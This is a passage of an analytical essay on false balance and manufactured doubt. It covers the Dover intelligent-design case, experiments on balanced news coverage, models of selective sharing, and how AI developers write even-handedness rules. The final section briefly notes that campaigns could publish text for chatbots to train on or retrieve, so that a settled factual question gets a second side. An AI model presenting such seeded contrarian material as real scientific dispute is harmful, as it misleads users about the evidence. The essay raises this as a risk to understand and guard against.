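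The case also revealed the board's motives. Buckingham had collected $850 at his church for the sixty copies of *Pandas*, and the money had gone through board president Alan Bonsell's father. Jones found that Buckingham and Alan Bonsell had both lied about this under oath. He also found that the board had consulted no scientists and ignored its own science teachers, which suggests that it was not trying to improve the science course.

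Jones ruled for the parents on 20 December. He held that intelligent design was not science because it allowed supernatural causes, because it repeated the contrived dualism that the court had rejected in *McLean*, and because scientists had refuted its attacks on evolution. Jones could treat intelligent design as both untestable and refuted without contradiction because he separated two claims. Irreducible complexity is a claim about what evolution can't do, and biologists can test it by looking for useful intermediate forms. The claim that a designer was responsible doesn't follow from it, and Jones thought no experiment could test that claim.

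Jones cared more about how well scientists had supported each position than about giving each side its share of time. Wikipedia's guidance to editors on fringe theories is roughly the same. Fuller had defended intelligent design as deserving a kind of affirmative action because it had not gained acceptance among scientists. Jones answered that Dover's pupils could not have a different definition of science from everyone else's.

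The ruling is binding only in the federal court's district, the middle of Pennsylvania (Education Week, 2005). Dover's voters had removed the policy's supporters from the board that November, and the new members did not appeal, so no higher court considered the case.

### The Discovery Institute's defence

The Discovery Institute says it never wanted schools to require intelligent design, and the record on Dover supports this. It called for Dover's policy to be withdrawn on the day the parents sued, nine months before the trial. The blog post *The Dover ID Debate* (2004) quotes the institute's John West, who commended the board's intentions but thought the policy was "the wrong way to go about it". The institute still opposes such requirements, saying they politicise the theory and most teachers don't know enough to teach it accurately.

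The Discovery Institute still had ties to the Dover case. Its Wedge planners had expected design theory to enter public school science courses. The board took legal advice from the institute, and Buckingham insisted that the teachers watch the institute's film *Icons of Evolution*. Behe and Scott Minnich, a microbiologist who also testified for the board, were fellows of the institute, as The Scientist's *Discovery Institute's Silver Lining* notes. Education Next's *A Setback in Dover* suggests that the institute kept away from the defence because it may have expected to lose. The institute could have had that worry and also objected to the policy on principle.

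The institute also argues, correctly, that critical analysis is good teaching. Evolutionary biology has real disputes that a class could analyse, and Minnich described one at the trial. Researchers disagreed about whether the flagellum had evolved from the simpler structure that secretes proteins, the simpler structure had evolved from the flagellum, or both had a common ancestor. He called this a legitimate scientific inquiry and agreed that none of the work involved intelligent design. A teacher could give pupils the evidence for each possibility and let them argue. They would learn how biologists disagree without being told that biologists doubt evolution.

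"Teach the controversy" usually meant questioning whether evolution could account for such structures at all. Jones called the tactic of advocating teaching the controversy but not intelligent design itself "at best disingenuous, and at worst a canard". That seems too harsh for the many parents and teachers who simply liked the idea of open discussion. Jones did accept that many leading advocates held their beliefs sincerely, though that doesn't make the scientific controversy real.

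The complaint that scientists exclude dissenters unfairly is harder to judge. At the trial Behe conceded that no peer-reviewed article supported intelligent design with detailed experiments or calculations. That alone proves little, because prejudiced editors could have caused this as easily as a lack of good papers. But Behe and a colleague had published a paper on gene duplication, which the defence offered as support for intelligent design. The paper mentioned neither intelligent design nor irreducible complexity, and Behe admitted that with more realistic population sizes the research might favour evolution. Behe and Minnich had also proposed testing whether bacteria could evolve a flagellum in the laboratory. Nobody in the movement had tried this experiment, although starting it did not require an editor's permission.

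After the ruling, the institute called Jones an "activist" judge and accused him of trying to censor science education. HeraldNet's *Seattle think tank lashes out against 'intelligent design' ruling* (2005) also reports a more reasonable complaint, that he could have found the policy an unconstitutional promotion of religion without ruling on whether intelligent design is science. Scientists might not want judges to settle what counts as science either. Jones answered that he needed to decide the question to judge the policy, and that doing so might spare another court a second long trial. The charge of censorship is weaker, because he barred the policy from public school science classes in Dover but wrote that people should continue to study, debate and discuss intelligent design.

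### Laws that give teachers permission

The campaign's request for fairness was popular. At a Pew Research Center event before the trial, a speaker cited a poll in which two in three Americans supported teaching alternatives along with evolution. Cigarette makers had to persuade people that a scientific dispute existed, but supporters of intelligent design could rely on existing public support for teaching both sides. Voters have a legitimate say in what schools teach, but they can't decide by vote how the flagellum evolved, and a school that presents two scientific alternatives implies to pupils that evidence supports both.

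After Dover, legislators returned to the academic freedom argument that Louisiana had used in its defence in 1987. Louisiana's Science Education Act of 2008 lets teachers use supplementary materials to help pupils analyse and critique scientific theories, and names evolution among its examples. Tennessee passed a law in 2012 that protects teachers who discuss the strengths and weaknesses of existing theories. West Virginia's law of 2024 forbids schools to stop teachers from answering pupils' questions about scientific theories of how life or the universe began. Its sponsors first proposed naming intelligent design, but the final text does not mention it.

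None of these laws requires a teacher to do anything, so parents have no official statement to challenge in court. They would have to find out what a particular teacher said in a particular lesson. The laws' effect on classrooms is also hard to measure, because teachers don't have to report using them. A biology teacher in Tennessee might use the protection to criticise evolution or to teach Minnich's dispute about the flagellum, or might never use it. The laws do leave teachers free to defend evolution as strongly as they like, as supporters can fairly point out, but Louisiana's teachers already had that freedom in 1987, which is partly why the Supreme Court doubted the state's motives.

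A challenge would also face a different legal test from the one in Dover. Jones asked whether the policy had a secular purpose and whether an informed observer would see it as endorsing religion. In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), a case about a football coach's prayers, the Supreme Court said it had abandoned both tests. It did not overrule *Edwards*, so public schools still may not require creation science, but judges would need other reasons to strike down a subtler policy.

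The Louisiana and Tennessee laws also name global warming among the subjects for critical discussion. The parents in Dover won because the school was promoting a religious belief. If a teacher presented human-caused warming as an open scientific question, parents would probably have no such case, however badly the lesson misrepresented the evidence.

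## Experiments on how readers take balanced reports

A campaign that asks for balance depends on the audience seeing two speakers and concluding that experts disagree. To test whether people draw that conclusion, researchers have randomly assigned them to read or watch different versions of a report, then compared their answers. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the version they saw.

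The experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Perceived expert agreement is how much a person thinks experts agree, personal belief is what the person thinks is true, and policy support is what they want the government to do. One may change without the others. Someone who hears the radio programme about lead in the tap water might decide that chemists are divided, still think the water is dangerous because a neighbour fell ill, and oppose new pipes because of the cost.

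### Adding a second side to a news story

In *Testing Public (Un)Certainty of Science*, Corbett and Durfee (2004) gave 209 undergraduates at the University of Utah a news story about a real finding that part of the West Antarctic ice sheet was getting thicker. One version included criticism of the finding from other scientists, another included a paragraph of context explaining that more studies had found the ice melting, a third included both, and a fourth included neither. The students then rated, on a six-point scale, how certain the story made global warming appear.

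The version with neither critics nor context scored 2.7, the one with critics 3.1, the one with both 3.7 and the one with context alone 4.1. Context alone raised the rating by 1.4 points, a large effect for one paragraph. Corbett and Durfee also conclude that controversy reduced certainty, but their figures hardly support this, because the version with critics scored slightly higher than the one with neither addition, and the difference was small enough to be chance.

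The choice of story probably explains this. The thickening ice was the finding that cast doubt on global warming, so the scientists who disputed it were defending the mainstream view, whereas the critics in a falsely balanced story attack it. The experiment is good evidence that context helps, but it can't show whether a contrarian makes readers doubt. It also measured only how the story came across to the students, which may differ from what they thought about the climate or about climate scientists in general.

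Two experiments tested the effect of balance more directly, using articles about vaccines and autism. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, Dixon and Clarke (2013) randomly assigned 327 participants to articles that claimed a link between the two, denied one, presented both positions or dealt with something else. Those who read both positions were less certain that vaccines did not cause autism and more likely to believe that experts were divided. Dixon and Clarke used a nearly identical design with 320 undergraduates in *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013), where readers of the balanced article were also less likely to say they would vaccinate their future children.

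These effects were probably modest. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, used them as a guide when planning an experiment and expected an effect of about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the average. The undergraduates were also predicting what they would do as parents, and many could change their minds before then.

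A bigger problem is that the balanced article contained claims that the reassuring article left out. A student who had never heard that vaccines might cause autism could have been reacting to that claim rather than to the two-sided format. It was also reasonable to infer that experts were divided, since the students had no information about how many held each position.

### Readers who had the exact count

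In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) thought the earlier evidence supported a distorting effect of false balance, but was slim and partly inconsistent. In 2012, for example, Jensen and Hurley gave people pairs of news articles on two scientific controversies. When the two articles disagreed, readers became less certain about one issue and more certain about the other.

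In one of Koehler's experiments, 393 Americans taking part online each read a statement and saw how a panel of prominent economists had voted on it. In one vote, 93 per cent of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than rules on cars' fuel economy, 5 per cent were uncertain and 2 per cent disagreed. In another, 40 per cent agreed that technology was a central reason for stagnant wages and 24 per cent disagreed. Some participants saw only the percentages, while others also read a short comment from an economist on each side, labelled with that economist's position.

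The comments told participants nothing new about how the panel had voted. Koehler asked, for instance, how likely two economists picked at random from the panel were to share an opinion. For the carbon tax the percentages give the answer:

0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02² ≈ 0.87

The chance is about 87 per cent, with or without the comments. Yet people who read the comments perceived less agreement on the questions where the economists overwhelmingly agreed. The comments made little difference on the divided questions, so readers became worse at telling a near-consensus from a split. The effect was small, accounting for roughly 3 per cent of the variation in answers that other factors left unexplained.

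The effect was also uneven. It was clear when Koehler asked how much agreement there was, but too weak to rule out chance when he asked how many of twenty additional economists would agree. Readers could easily answer the second question by copying the percentage from the table, so some may have remembered the number while losing their sense of what it meant.

Koehler found much the same with film reviews in three experiments, each with between 195 and 301 participants. Participants saw how many critics had liked, disliked or had mixed feelings about each of ten unnamed films, and estimated its overall score out of 100 on a review website. Some also saw excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews. They were worse at separating acclaimed films from mediocre ones, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations in the three experiments. The effect was largest in the third, where participants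 had to rate each excerpt, which forced them to read it. The distortion looks smaller in points. Participants who saw excerpts gave the acclaimed films an average of 88.4 in the first experiment and 84.0 in the third, compared with 90.0 and 88.9 from those who saw only the counts.

In two of the film experiments, another group read two typical reviews instead of two extreme ones. Their accuracy was between that of the other two groups and didn't differ reliably from either. So Koehler only partly separated the effect of conflicting quotations from the effect of reading any quotations.

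I still consider these the most important experiments on false balance, because readers could still underestimate the agreement even when they knew the exact count and knew that Koehler had picked one comment from each side. Similarly, a radio presenter who announces that twenty-nine of thirty laboratories found lead may not stop listeners from underestimating the agreement after they hear two opposing chemists.

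Koehler suggests several explanations. People are bad at allowing for how evidence was selected. In an older experiment, participants who watched an interview with a cruel prison guard thought worse of guards in general, even though they knew he wasn't typical. Two opposed comments may also lead readers to picture two camps and move their own views towards the middle, or the conflict may make them less confident. Koehler didn't test these explanations against each other.

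He also didn't test a scientific topic. Readers with strong opinions about climate change might find it easier to dismiss a lone dissenter they disliked, or they might seize on one who agreed with them.

### Telling readers where the evidence lies

A weight-of-evidence statement tells readers how much evidence or expert opinion stands on each side. Before Koehler, other researchers had found that this information reduces the effect of false balance. His results don't show that such statements are useless, because all his participants had the numbers. He measured how much damage the comments did despite the numbers, but didn't test how much worse readers would have done without them.

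The form of the statement seems to matter. In one study that Koehler reviews, Kortenkamp and Basten found that describing an expert as one of the few who disagreed did not fully remove the distortion. In another, Dixon and colleagues found that numbers protected people's beliefs about vaccines and autism better when accompanied by a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

In *When Fairness is Flawed*, Imundo and Rapp (2021) tested weight-of-evidence statements as a remedy in three experiments on climate change. Contrarian views lowered perceived expert agreement even when the consensus view appeared beside them, and the contrarian's expertise made no difference. If that holds more widely, the tobacco industry may have needed eminent sceptics like Clarence Cook Little more to get past editors than to persuade readers. A weight-of-evidence statement after the articles helped counteract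 the drop in perceived agreement. Rapp explains in Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* that people often lack the time or skills to evaluate the information themselves.

*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) compared a statement of the scientific consensus on climate change with a warning about the tactic. The study analysed answers from 714 people in an American sample chosen to match the population in sex, age and income. One group read no article. The other four read a mock news story in which mainstream climate scientists presented their research and contrarian scientists then rejected it. Of these four groups, one read only the story, one first read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, one first read the warning, and one first read both. The table gives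 average answers, with higher scores meaning stronger belief or support.

| What people read | Perceived expert agreement | Belief in human-caused warming | Support for climate policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% | 3.40 | 3.55 |
| Balanced story | 63.5% | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| Consensus statement, then story | 86.1% | 3.52 | 3.70 |
| Warning, then story | 70.0% | 3.46 | 3.53 |
| Both, then story | 83.9% | 3.53 | 3.61 |

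The story by itself lowered perceived agreement by 5.4 percentage points, and strong supporters of free markets were the most affected. This result was only just statistically significant. Readers of the story also had to pass an extra attention check, so they may have been slightly more careful than the comparison group, which weakens the comparison a little.

The consensus statement had a much larger effect, but this partly reflects memory, because participants read the figure of 97 per cent shortly before they had to estimate it. Their average estimate was still only 86 per cent. Perhaps the contrarians lowered their estimates, or perhaps participants never fully believed the figure. A group that read the statement without the story could have settled this, but the experiment didn't include one.

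### Warning the audience about the tactic

The warning in Cook's experiment described how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse people about how much scientists agreed. It didn't mention the story participants were about to read. Psychologists call this kind of warning inoculation, because people see a weakened form of a misleading argument, together with its refutation, before the real one. Warned readers put scientific agreement at 70.0 per cent, about the same as people who had read no story. The warning also lowered their trust in contrarian scientists.

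In a second experiment, with 392 people, Cook and his colleagues used a cruder kind of misinformation, a petition against the climate consensus with more than 31,000 signatures, most from people with no expertise in climate science. Strong free-market supporters became more doubtful about global warming after reading about the petition. Some participants had first seen an old advertisement in which 20,679 physicians called Lucky Strike cigarettes less irritating, with an explanation of how advertisers use people who only look like experts. Among these participants, the petition did not widen the disagreement between free-market supporters and others.

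Schmid and colleagues tested a warning on viewers of a mock television discussion. The 887 participants, nearly all German university students, first learned about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine against it. They then watched the discussion, in which an opponent of the vaccine questioned its safety and the honesty of the health authorities. Afterwards, participants thought less of the vaccine and were less willing to have it.

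The researchers first varied the number of guests on each side. Some students saw three advocates of vaccination and three opponents, while others saw five advocates and one opponent. In most versions only one person on each side spoke, but in the third experiment all six did. Outnumbering the opponent had no reliable effect in any of the three experiments. Producers who invite guests in rough proportion to expert opinion may have expected one. But five to one may not look overwhelming, and viewers might have counted the advocates as a single source because they all worked for the same agency.

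The warning, a short explanation of false balance on the fictional broadcaster's website, did better. Some students in the second and third experiments read it before the discussion, and their willingness to be vaccinated and confidence in the vaccine fell less than other students' did. Their general attitude to vaccination also held up better in the second experiment, but not reliably in the third. The warning accounted for about 2 to 4 per cent of the variation in how far willingness changed, after allowing for other factors, compared with 8 to 13 per cent for an advocate who answered the opponent's claims. But the warning also worked when the advocate said nothing, and a broadcaster could show the same text before every programme.

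Students may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since they had just read an official-looking warning. A general warning could also make people suspicious of an honest disagreement. Every discussion in these experiments included someone spreading misinformation, so the experiments can't show how a warned viewer would treat Joseph Berkson's early objections to the smoking studies, which were reasonable when he made them.

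### From expert agreement to belief and policy

In Cook's first experiment, both the balanced story and the consensus statement affected perceived expert agreement most and support for climate policy least. The balanced story lowered perceived agreement by about 0.24 standard deviations, belief in human-caused warming by about 0.17 and policy support by about 0.06. Only the first of these effects was statistically significant. Compared with the story alone, adding the consensus statement raised perceived agreement by more than one standard deviation, belief by 0.3 and policy support by 0.2, but the last two effects were not statistically significant.

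According to Cook and colleagues, an experiment by McCright and three co-authors found that falsely balanced articles reduced acceptance of climate change and support for cutting emissions. Climate misinformation in that experiment had the largest effect on conservatives and none on liberals, so an average across all readers could hide an effect on some of them.

Some psychologists call perceived scientific consensus a "gateway belief" because they think changing it gradually changes people's other attitudes. The evidence is contested, and *The "Gateway Belief" illusion*, a critical reanalysis of one supporting study, cites experiments that failed to show the effect. Bolsen and Druckman found in 2017 that telling people about the consensus had no impact on their support for climate policy and backfired among politically sophisticated Republicans. In the same year, Dixon, Hmielowski and Ma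 partly replicated the criticized study and found that such messages did not change beliefs about climate change. Surveys can't settle the matter because, although people who accept global warming also tend to think that scientists agree about it, some of them may be attributing their own opinion to the scientists.

Personal opinions changed more easily in the vaccine experiments, where Dixon and Clarke's balanced article and Schmid's discussion both affected certainty and intentions. One likely reason is that few people had taken a political side on vaccines and autism, and nobody could have taken one on the disease Schmid's team invented. Cook's participants already had opinions on climate change, and their support for free markets predicted those opinions far better than anything they read in the experiment. If this explanation is right, balanced coverage does the most harm when a subject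 is new to people, as the link between smoking and lung cancer was in 1954.

Policy support may not be the best measure of what a campaign gains, however, because a company can also benefit when the question just looks unsettled. Koehler asked participants whether the economists agreed enough for the government to act on their advice, which is different from asking whether people favour a carbon tax. The opposing comments made participants less likely to think there was enough agreement on the two questions where nearly all the economists agreed.

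No one knows how long these effects last. Koehler's film experiments took about five minutes, and the students in Schmid's experiments gave their final answers after a single discussion. Schmid and colleagues suggest that future studies test how long a warning keeps working. The tobacco companies, by contrast, repeated their message for decades. If the effect of each article fades overnight, readers would need a steady supply of articles to stay in doubt. But if even part of the effect remains, years of balanced coverage could do much more than the five-point drop seen after one story.

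## A mathematical model of selective sharing and fair reporting

Researchers can't randomly assign countries to decades of balanced news, so philosophers of science have simulated something similar. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model in which the public learns about science from selected results. The simulated people have no prejudices and calculate correctly from everything they hear, so any false belief must come from chance or from how the evidence was selected.

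### Scientists, policy makers and a propagandist

Scientists in the model compare two options, A and B, such as two treatments for a disease. Everyone knows that A works half the time. B is new and works slightly more often, say 55 per cent of the time, but the scientists know only that the rate is either 55 or 45 per cent. Each scientist starts with a random credence, or degree of belief, that B is better. In every round, those who favour B test it a fixed number of times and share the results with the colleagues they are connected to. Those who favour A use A, which produces no new evidence about B.

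Everyone then updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A credence of 25 per cent in B equals odds of 1 to 3. Each success of B multiplies the odds by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same number, so the update depends only on the number of successes minus the number of failures. Six successes and four failures raise a credence of 25 per cent to 33 per cent, and four successes and six failures lower it to 18 per cent.

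Policy makers run no studies but hear from some of the scientists. They start out sceptical, with credences in B below 50 per cent. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and wants the policy makers to prefer A. In each round he passes on only the studies in which B failed more often than it succeeded. He doesn't fabricate results or interfere with the scientists. This is selective sharing, publicising only the genuine studies that favour one's side. The tobacco industry's research committee did much the same when it mailed doctors a booklet of favourable research.

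In many of the simulations, the scientists all became more than 99 per cent sure that B was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain that A was. Occasionally, chance results led the scientists to reject B, but Weatherall and colleagues left those runs out because they wanted to know what the public believes when scientists get the answer right.

### When selective sharing works

The propagandist depends on studies that come out wrong by chance. If B works 55 per cent of the time and each study has 10 trials, about 26 per cent of honest studies favour A, 50 per cent favour B and the rest tie. If 20 scientists are all testing B, an average of 5.2 studies favour A in each round, each with about three more failures than successes. By passing these on, the propagandist takes nearly 16 off a policy maker's tally of successes minus failures. Each scientist the policy maker hears from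 directly adds only 1 on average, so she must listen to at least 16 of the 20 to make progress towards the truth.

This calculation, like the main version of the model, lets the policy maker count a study twice if she hears about it from both the scientist and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues kept the double counting because repetition can make evidence more persuasive. That seems realistic, as *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), a review of such models, cites an experiment in which people did not properly discount repeated information. When Weatherall's team removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern stayed similar. In the example, she would then need to hear from 9 of the 20 scientists.

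Larger studies help much more. With 100 trials each, only about 13 per cent of studies would favour A, and a typical study would add 10 to the tally. Hearing from two of the twenty scientists would be enough. A bigger difference between A and B also leaves the propagandist with fewer studies that favour A. Larger studies don't always help, however. A misleading result from a larger study is more convincing, and if A and B are almost equally good, somewhat larger studies can favour A more often.

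Adding more scientists doesn't necessarily help. If the field doubled to forty and the policy maker still listened to sixteen, the propagandist would have twice as many misleading studies to send her, while she would hear no more from the scientists. Slow scientific debate can also help the propagandist. Zollman's earlier work showed that scientists who share results with fewer colleagues take longer to agree but are often more likely to reach the right answer, because a few unlucky studies can't convince everyone at once. But if the propagandist is winning, every extra round of debate gives him more results to pass on, so slow agreement can harm the public even when it helps the scientists.

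Weatherall and colleagues therefore suggest that funders pay for a few large studies rather than many small ones, or that scientists combine small studies before publishing them. Either change would leave a propagandist fewer misleading results to select.

### Running studies and hiding the failures

In a second version of the model, the propagandist pays for his own studies of B and publishes only those that favour A. Weatherall and colleagues call this biased production. Again he falsifies nothing and tests B exactly as the scientists do.

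He does best by making each study as small as possible. With money for 1,000 trials, he could run 1,000 studies of one trial each, publish the 450 or so in which B failed, and leave the impression that B had never worked. If he put all the trials into one study, it would almost certainly favour B and he would have nothing to publish. Journals would be unlikely to accept a study of one patient, but the example shows why a sponsor might prefer ten small studies to one large one.

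Independent scientists help the public more under biased production than under selective sharing, because the propagandist no longer uses their results. Adding more of them consistently improved the policy makers' beliefs. Biased production also costs more than selective sharing, may not produce the desired results, and gives critics a reason to dismiss the research because of who paid for it. Weatherall and colleagues conclude that selective sharing is often the better strategy, especially in large fields with small studies. A company with few independent studies to choose from might still have to pay for its own.

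Companies can also influence which independent studies exist. In what Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner call "industrial selection," a company finds scientists whose methods already tend to give favorable results and funds more of their work. One class of heart drugs looked highly successful in industry-funded studies that measured irregular heartbeats. Later studies that counted deaths found that the drugs made patients substantially more likely to die.

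### One study from each side

Weatherall and colleagues then replaced the propagandist with a journalist who does not want to mislead anyone. Policy makers now get all their information from the journalist, who reports one randomly chosen study favouring A and one favouring B in each round. If no new study supports one side, the journalist repeats the last study reported for that side. The team named this rule after the Fairness Doctrine, though it is stricter than the doctrine was.

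The team compared this journalist with one who reports two randomly chosen studies and one who reports everything. On average, fair reporting never gave the policy makers more accurate beliefs than either alternative, and it often gave them much less accurate ones. Whenever the scientists reached the truth, the policy makers still moved towards it, but more slowly.

The example with 10 trials per study shows how much more slowly. Take a reader who starts with 25 per cent credence in B and sees two studies a round. Two random studies add an average of 2 to her tally, so after ten rounds it stands at 20, and her odds are:

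1/3 × (0.55/0.45)²⁰ ≈ 18.4

That is a credence of about 95 per cent. Under fair reporting, the two studies in each pair nearly cancel out. An average study favouring B has about 3.55 more successes than failures, and an average study favouring A has about 3.03 more failures than successes. Each pair therefore adds a net of just over half a success, and ten pairs add about 5.3. Her odds are then about 0.96 to 1, a credence of 49 per cent.

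| Rounds of reporting | Credence in B, two random studies a round | Credence in B, one study from each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 71% | 36% |
| 10 | 95% | 49% |
| 20 | over 99% | 73% |
| 40 | over 99% | 96% |

The table follows the average tally, which amounts to averaging the logarithm of the odds. Individual readers would vary a lot, since ten rounds contain only twenty small studies. But the typical reader of fair reports needs about 38 rounds to become as confident as the other reader is after ten. She learns only because B's good results count for it slightly more than its bad results count against it. The journalist has hidden the more useful fact that studies favouring B are almost twice as common.

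A company selling A would prefer the propagandist, who can make policy makers nearly certain of the wrong answer, but it still gains something from the fair journalist. After ten rounds, the journalist's reader is almost exactly undecided, although twenty randomly chosen studies would have convinced her.

It is less clear how far this applies to tobacco. The model assumes that honest studies often reach the wrong conclusion, but Brandt knew of no substantial study of smoking from the 1950s that did. The industry mostly supplied reporters with objections and suggestions of other possible causes of cancer. The model fits a field of small, noisy studies better. Weatherall and colleagues accept that modelling alone can't establish what happened, but argue that, together with the historical record, it gives strong reasons to think the tobacco strategy delayed action.

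### Readers who ignore what they don't expect

*The Best Paper You'll Read Today* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall, 2023) uses a different model, in which readers estimate a quantity, such as the severity of hurricane seasons, instead of choosing between two hypotheses. People regard some level of severity as normal, and a fair journalist reports one season below that level for every season above it, however rare mild seasons have become.

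Suppose people consider a season with a score of 0 normal and higher scores are worse, but seasons now average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. About 84 per cent of seasons are then worse than normal. The journalist reports severe and mild seasons equally often, and a reader who takes the reports at face value puts the average at about 0.4. She correctly believes that seasons are worse than normal but underestimates by how much. More reports won't correct her, because they have the same misleading average. In the first model, readers had only two hypotheses to choose from, so even evidence that only slightly favoured the right one eventually convinced them.

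Fair reporting also reduced the average error across all the simulations, because some of the journalists exaggerated or reported only extreme events, and balance moved their readers' estimates back towards the middle. Without those distortions, fair reporting did not improve readers' estimates.

Mohseni and colleagues then gave the readers confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. The further a report was from a reader's current estimate, the more likely the reader was to ignore it. Fair reporting was now associated with larger errors. It produced two clusters of reports, one on each side of the normal level, and readers tended to settle near the cluster closer to their existing beliefs. Someone who expected mild seasons could find plenty of reports of them and disregard the rest. Two readers of the same newspaper could therefore reach very different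 estimates, even though every report in it was true.

The result depends on what level people regard as normal. If that level matched the true average, fair reporting would not distort the picture. Mohseni and colleagues point out that outside interests sometimes influence what the public sees as the middle, as they did on climate change. A campaign could therefore change what a fair journalist reports by shifting the apparent middle, without contacting the journalist.

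These readers are also simpler than real ones. They assume events follow a bell curve, don't notice when the reports form two clusters, and never come to doubt their sources. Mohseni and colleagues didn't simulate outlets that report only one side. They think a fairness requirement would probably improve beliefs in that case, since a reader who hears only about mild seasons would learn something from being told about a severe one.

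### Readers who know the selection rule

Readers in both models treat the reports as if nobody had selected them. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates how much this matters. A coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands tails two-thirds of the time. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If she chose those three flips in advance, the probability that the coin favours heads is 89 per cent. If her rule was to report every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability is 6 per cent.

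A policy maker could correct for selective sharing in the same way. Suppose she starts at 25 per cent credence in B and hears only from the propagandist, who sends her five typical studies favouring A. If she takes them at face value, her credence falls to about 2 per cent. But if she knows that twenty scientists ran studies and that he passes on every result favouring A, she can infer that the other fifteen did not favour it. If B were the worse option, about ten of the twenty should have favoured A, so her credence should rise to about 86 per cent.

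Real readers rarely know the rule so exactly. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policy makers might detect a propagandist by comparing his results with everyone else's. They also warn that some seemingly reasonable ways of discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently polarised.

A reader of the fair journalist needs to know how many studies favoured each side, because knowing his rule is not enough. He reports one study from each side whether B is better or worse, so his choice of studies is almost no evidence of which is true. In the example, a reader who knows his rule should draw the same conclusion from each pair as one who doesn't. If the journalist added that ten of that round's twenty studies favoured B, five favoured A and five tied, the count alone would raise a reader's credence that B is better from 25 to about 90 per cent, much further than ten rounds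 of paired studies would. Real readers might give the count less weight, as Koehler's participants did with the economists' votes.

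## Even-handedness in AI systems and the pressure on developers

Newspaper reporters each apply the habit of quoting both sides a little differently, whereas a chatbot's developer can write one rule and train a model to follow it in every conversation. Developers have good reasons to want an even-handed rule, because people of all political opinions use the same chatbot and few want it to tell them how to vote. But because one rule applies to every conversation, a party that dislikes a scientific finding can gain a great deal by changing which questions the rule covers.

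### What developers ask of their models

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, separates factual questions from moral ones. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. Slavery and genocide are exceptions, which the model should plainly call wrong.

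For topics with several perspectives, OpenAI wants its models to present the strongest arguments for each, with attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". This is close to due weight, the rule that a position gets space in proportion to its support in reliable sources. But acceptance and evidence can differ, as they did over evolution in American schools, and OpenAI doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. It does tell models to avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing perspective exists, so a model that treated evolution as an open question would break OpenAI's guidelines.

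Some questions assume something mistaken, such as "Why are scientists so divided over vaccines and autism?" OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

Anthropic makes much the same distinction in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company says Claude should offer balanced information on genuinely contested questions and mostly keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself. It adds that this does not justify false balance, and that Claude should state plainly what clear evidence supports.

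xAI, Elon Musk's company, began publishing the standing instructions for its chatbot Grok in May 2025. By July they told Grok to look for sources representing all parties whenever a question involved current events, subjective claims or statistics, and to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased. Statistics are often a matter of fact, so xAI drew the line between facts and values less clearly than the other two companies.

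### How a factual question gets a second side

Suppose a developer has trained its chatbot to answer factual questions from the evidence and to give both sides of controversial ones. A user asks whether the town's tap water contains lead, and the chatbot replies that twenty-nine of thirty laboratories found a dangerous level. The company that made the pipes, which would like a different answer, can't easily change the test results, but it may be able to get the question treated as controversial. If councillors start arguing about the water, a think tank issues a report and newspapers call the lead "hotly debated", the question begins to look like a political controversy. The developer may then apply its rule for controversial questions, and the chatbot will give both sides.

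In the 1950s, reporters had to telephone Clarence Cook Little for the tobacco industry's reply. A language model has already trained on many contrarian arguments and can write a fluent version in seconds, so a company wouldn't need to find a chemist to make its case. A campaign can also add to those arguments by publishing text meant for AI systems to train on or retrieve, without asking the developer for anything.

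Manufactured doubt campaigns work best when a developer applies its balance rule to whole topics. Whether a town should replace its pipes depends on money and priorities, so a chatbot can reasonably give several views, but measurements can settle whether the water contains lead. A good reply could handle the two questions differently within one paragraph. If the developer has marked the whole subject of water as controversial, however, the political argument about pipes will make the lead measurements look doubtful too. Senator Santorum's amendment on evolution relied on the same confusion between controversy among voters and controversy among scientists.

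### The order on "woke AI"

Governments can put pressure on developers as customers. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July, allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids models from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also forbids developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

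Read literally, the order rules out false balance on a settled question, because false balance is inaccurate. It doesn't mention climate change, vaccines or evolution. But the administration's AI Action Plan, released the same day, recommended deleting references to climate change, misinformation and DEI from a federal framework for managing AI risks.

The order's effect depends largely on what officials consider "reliable" and "ideological". Its description of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". People use these terms to make political judgements, but also for questions researchers can test, such as whether employers treat identical applications differently depending on the applicant's name. An official could call an accurate summary of such tests ideological.

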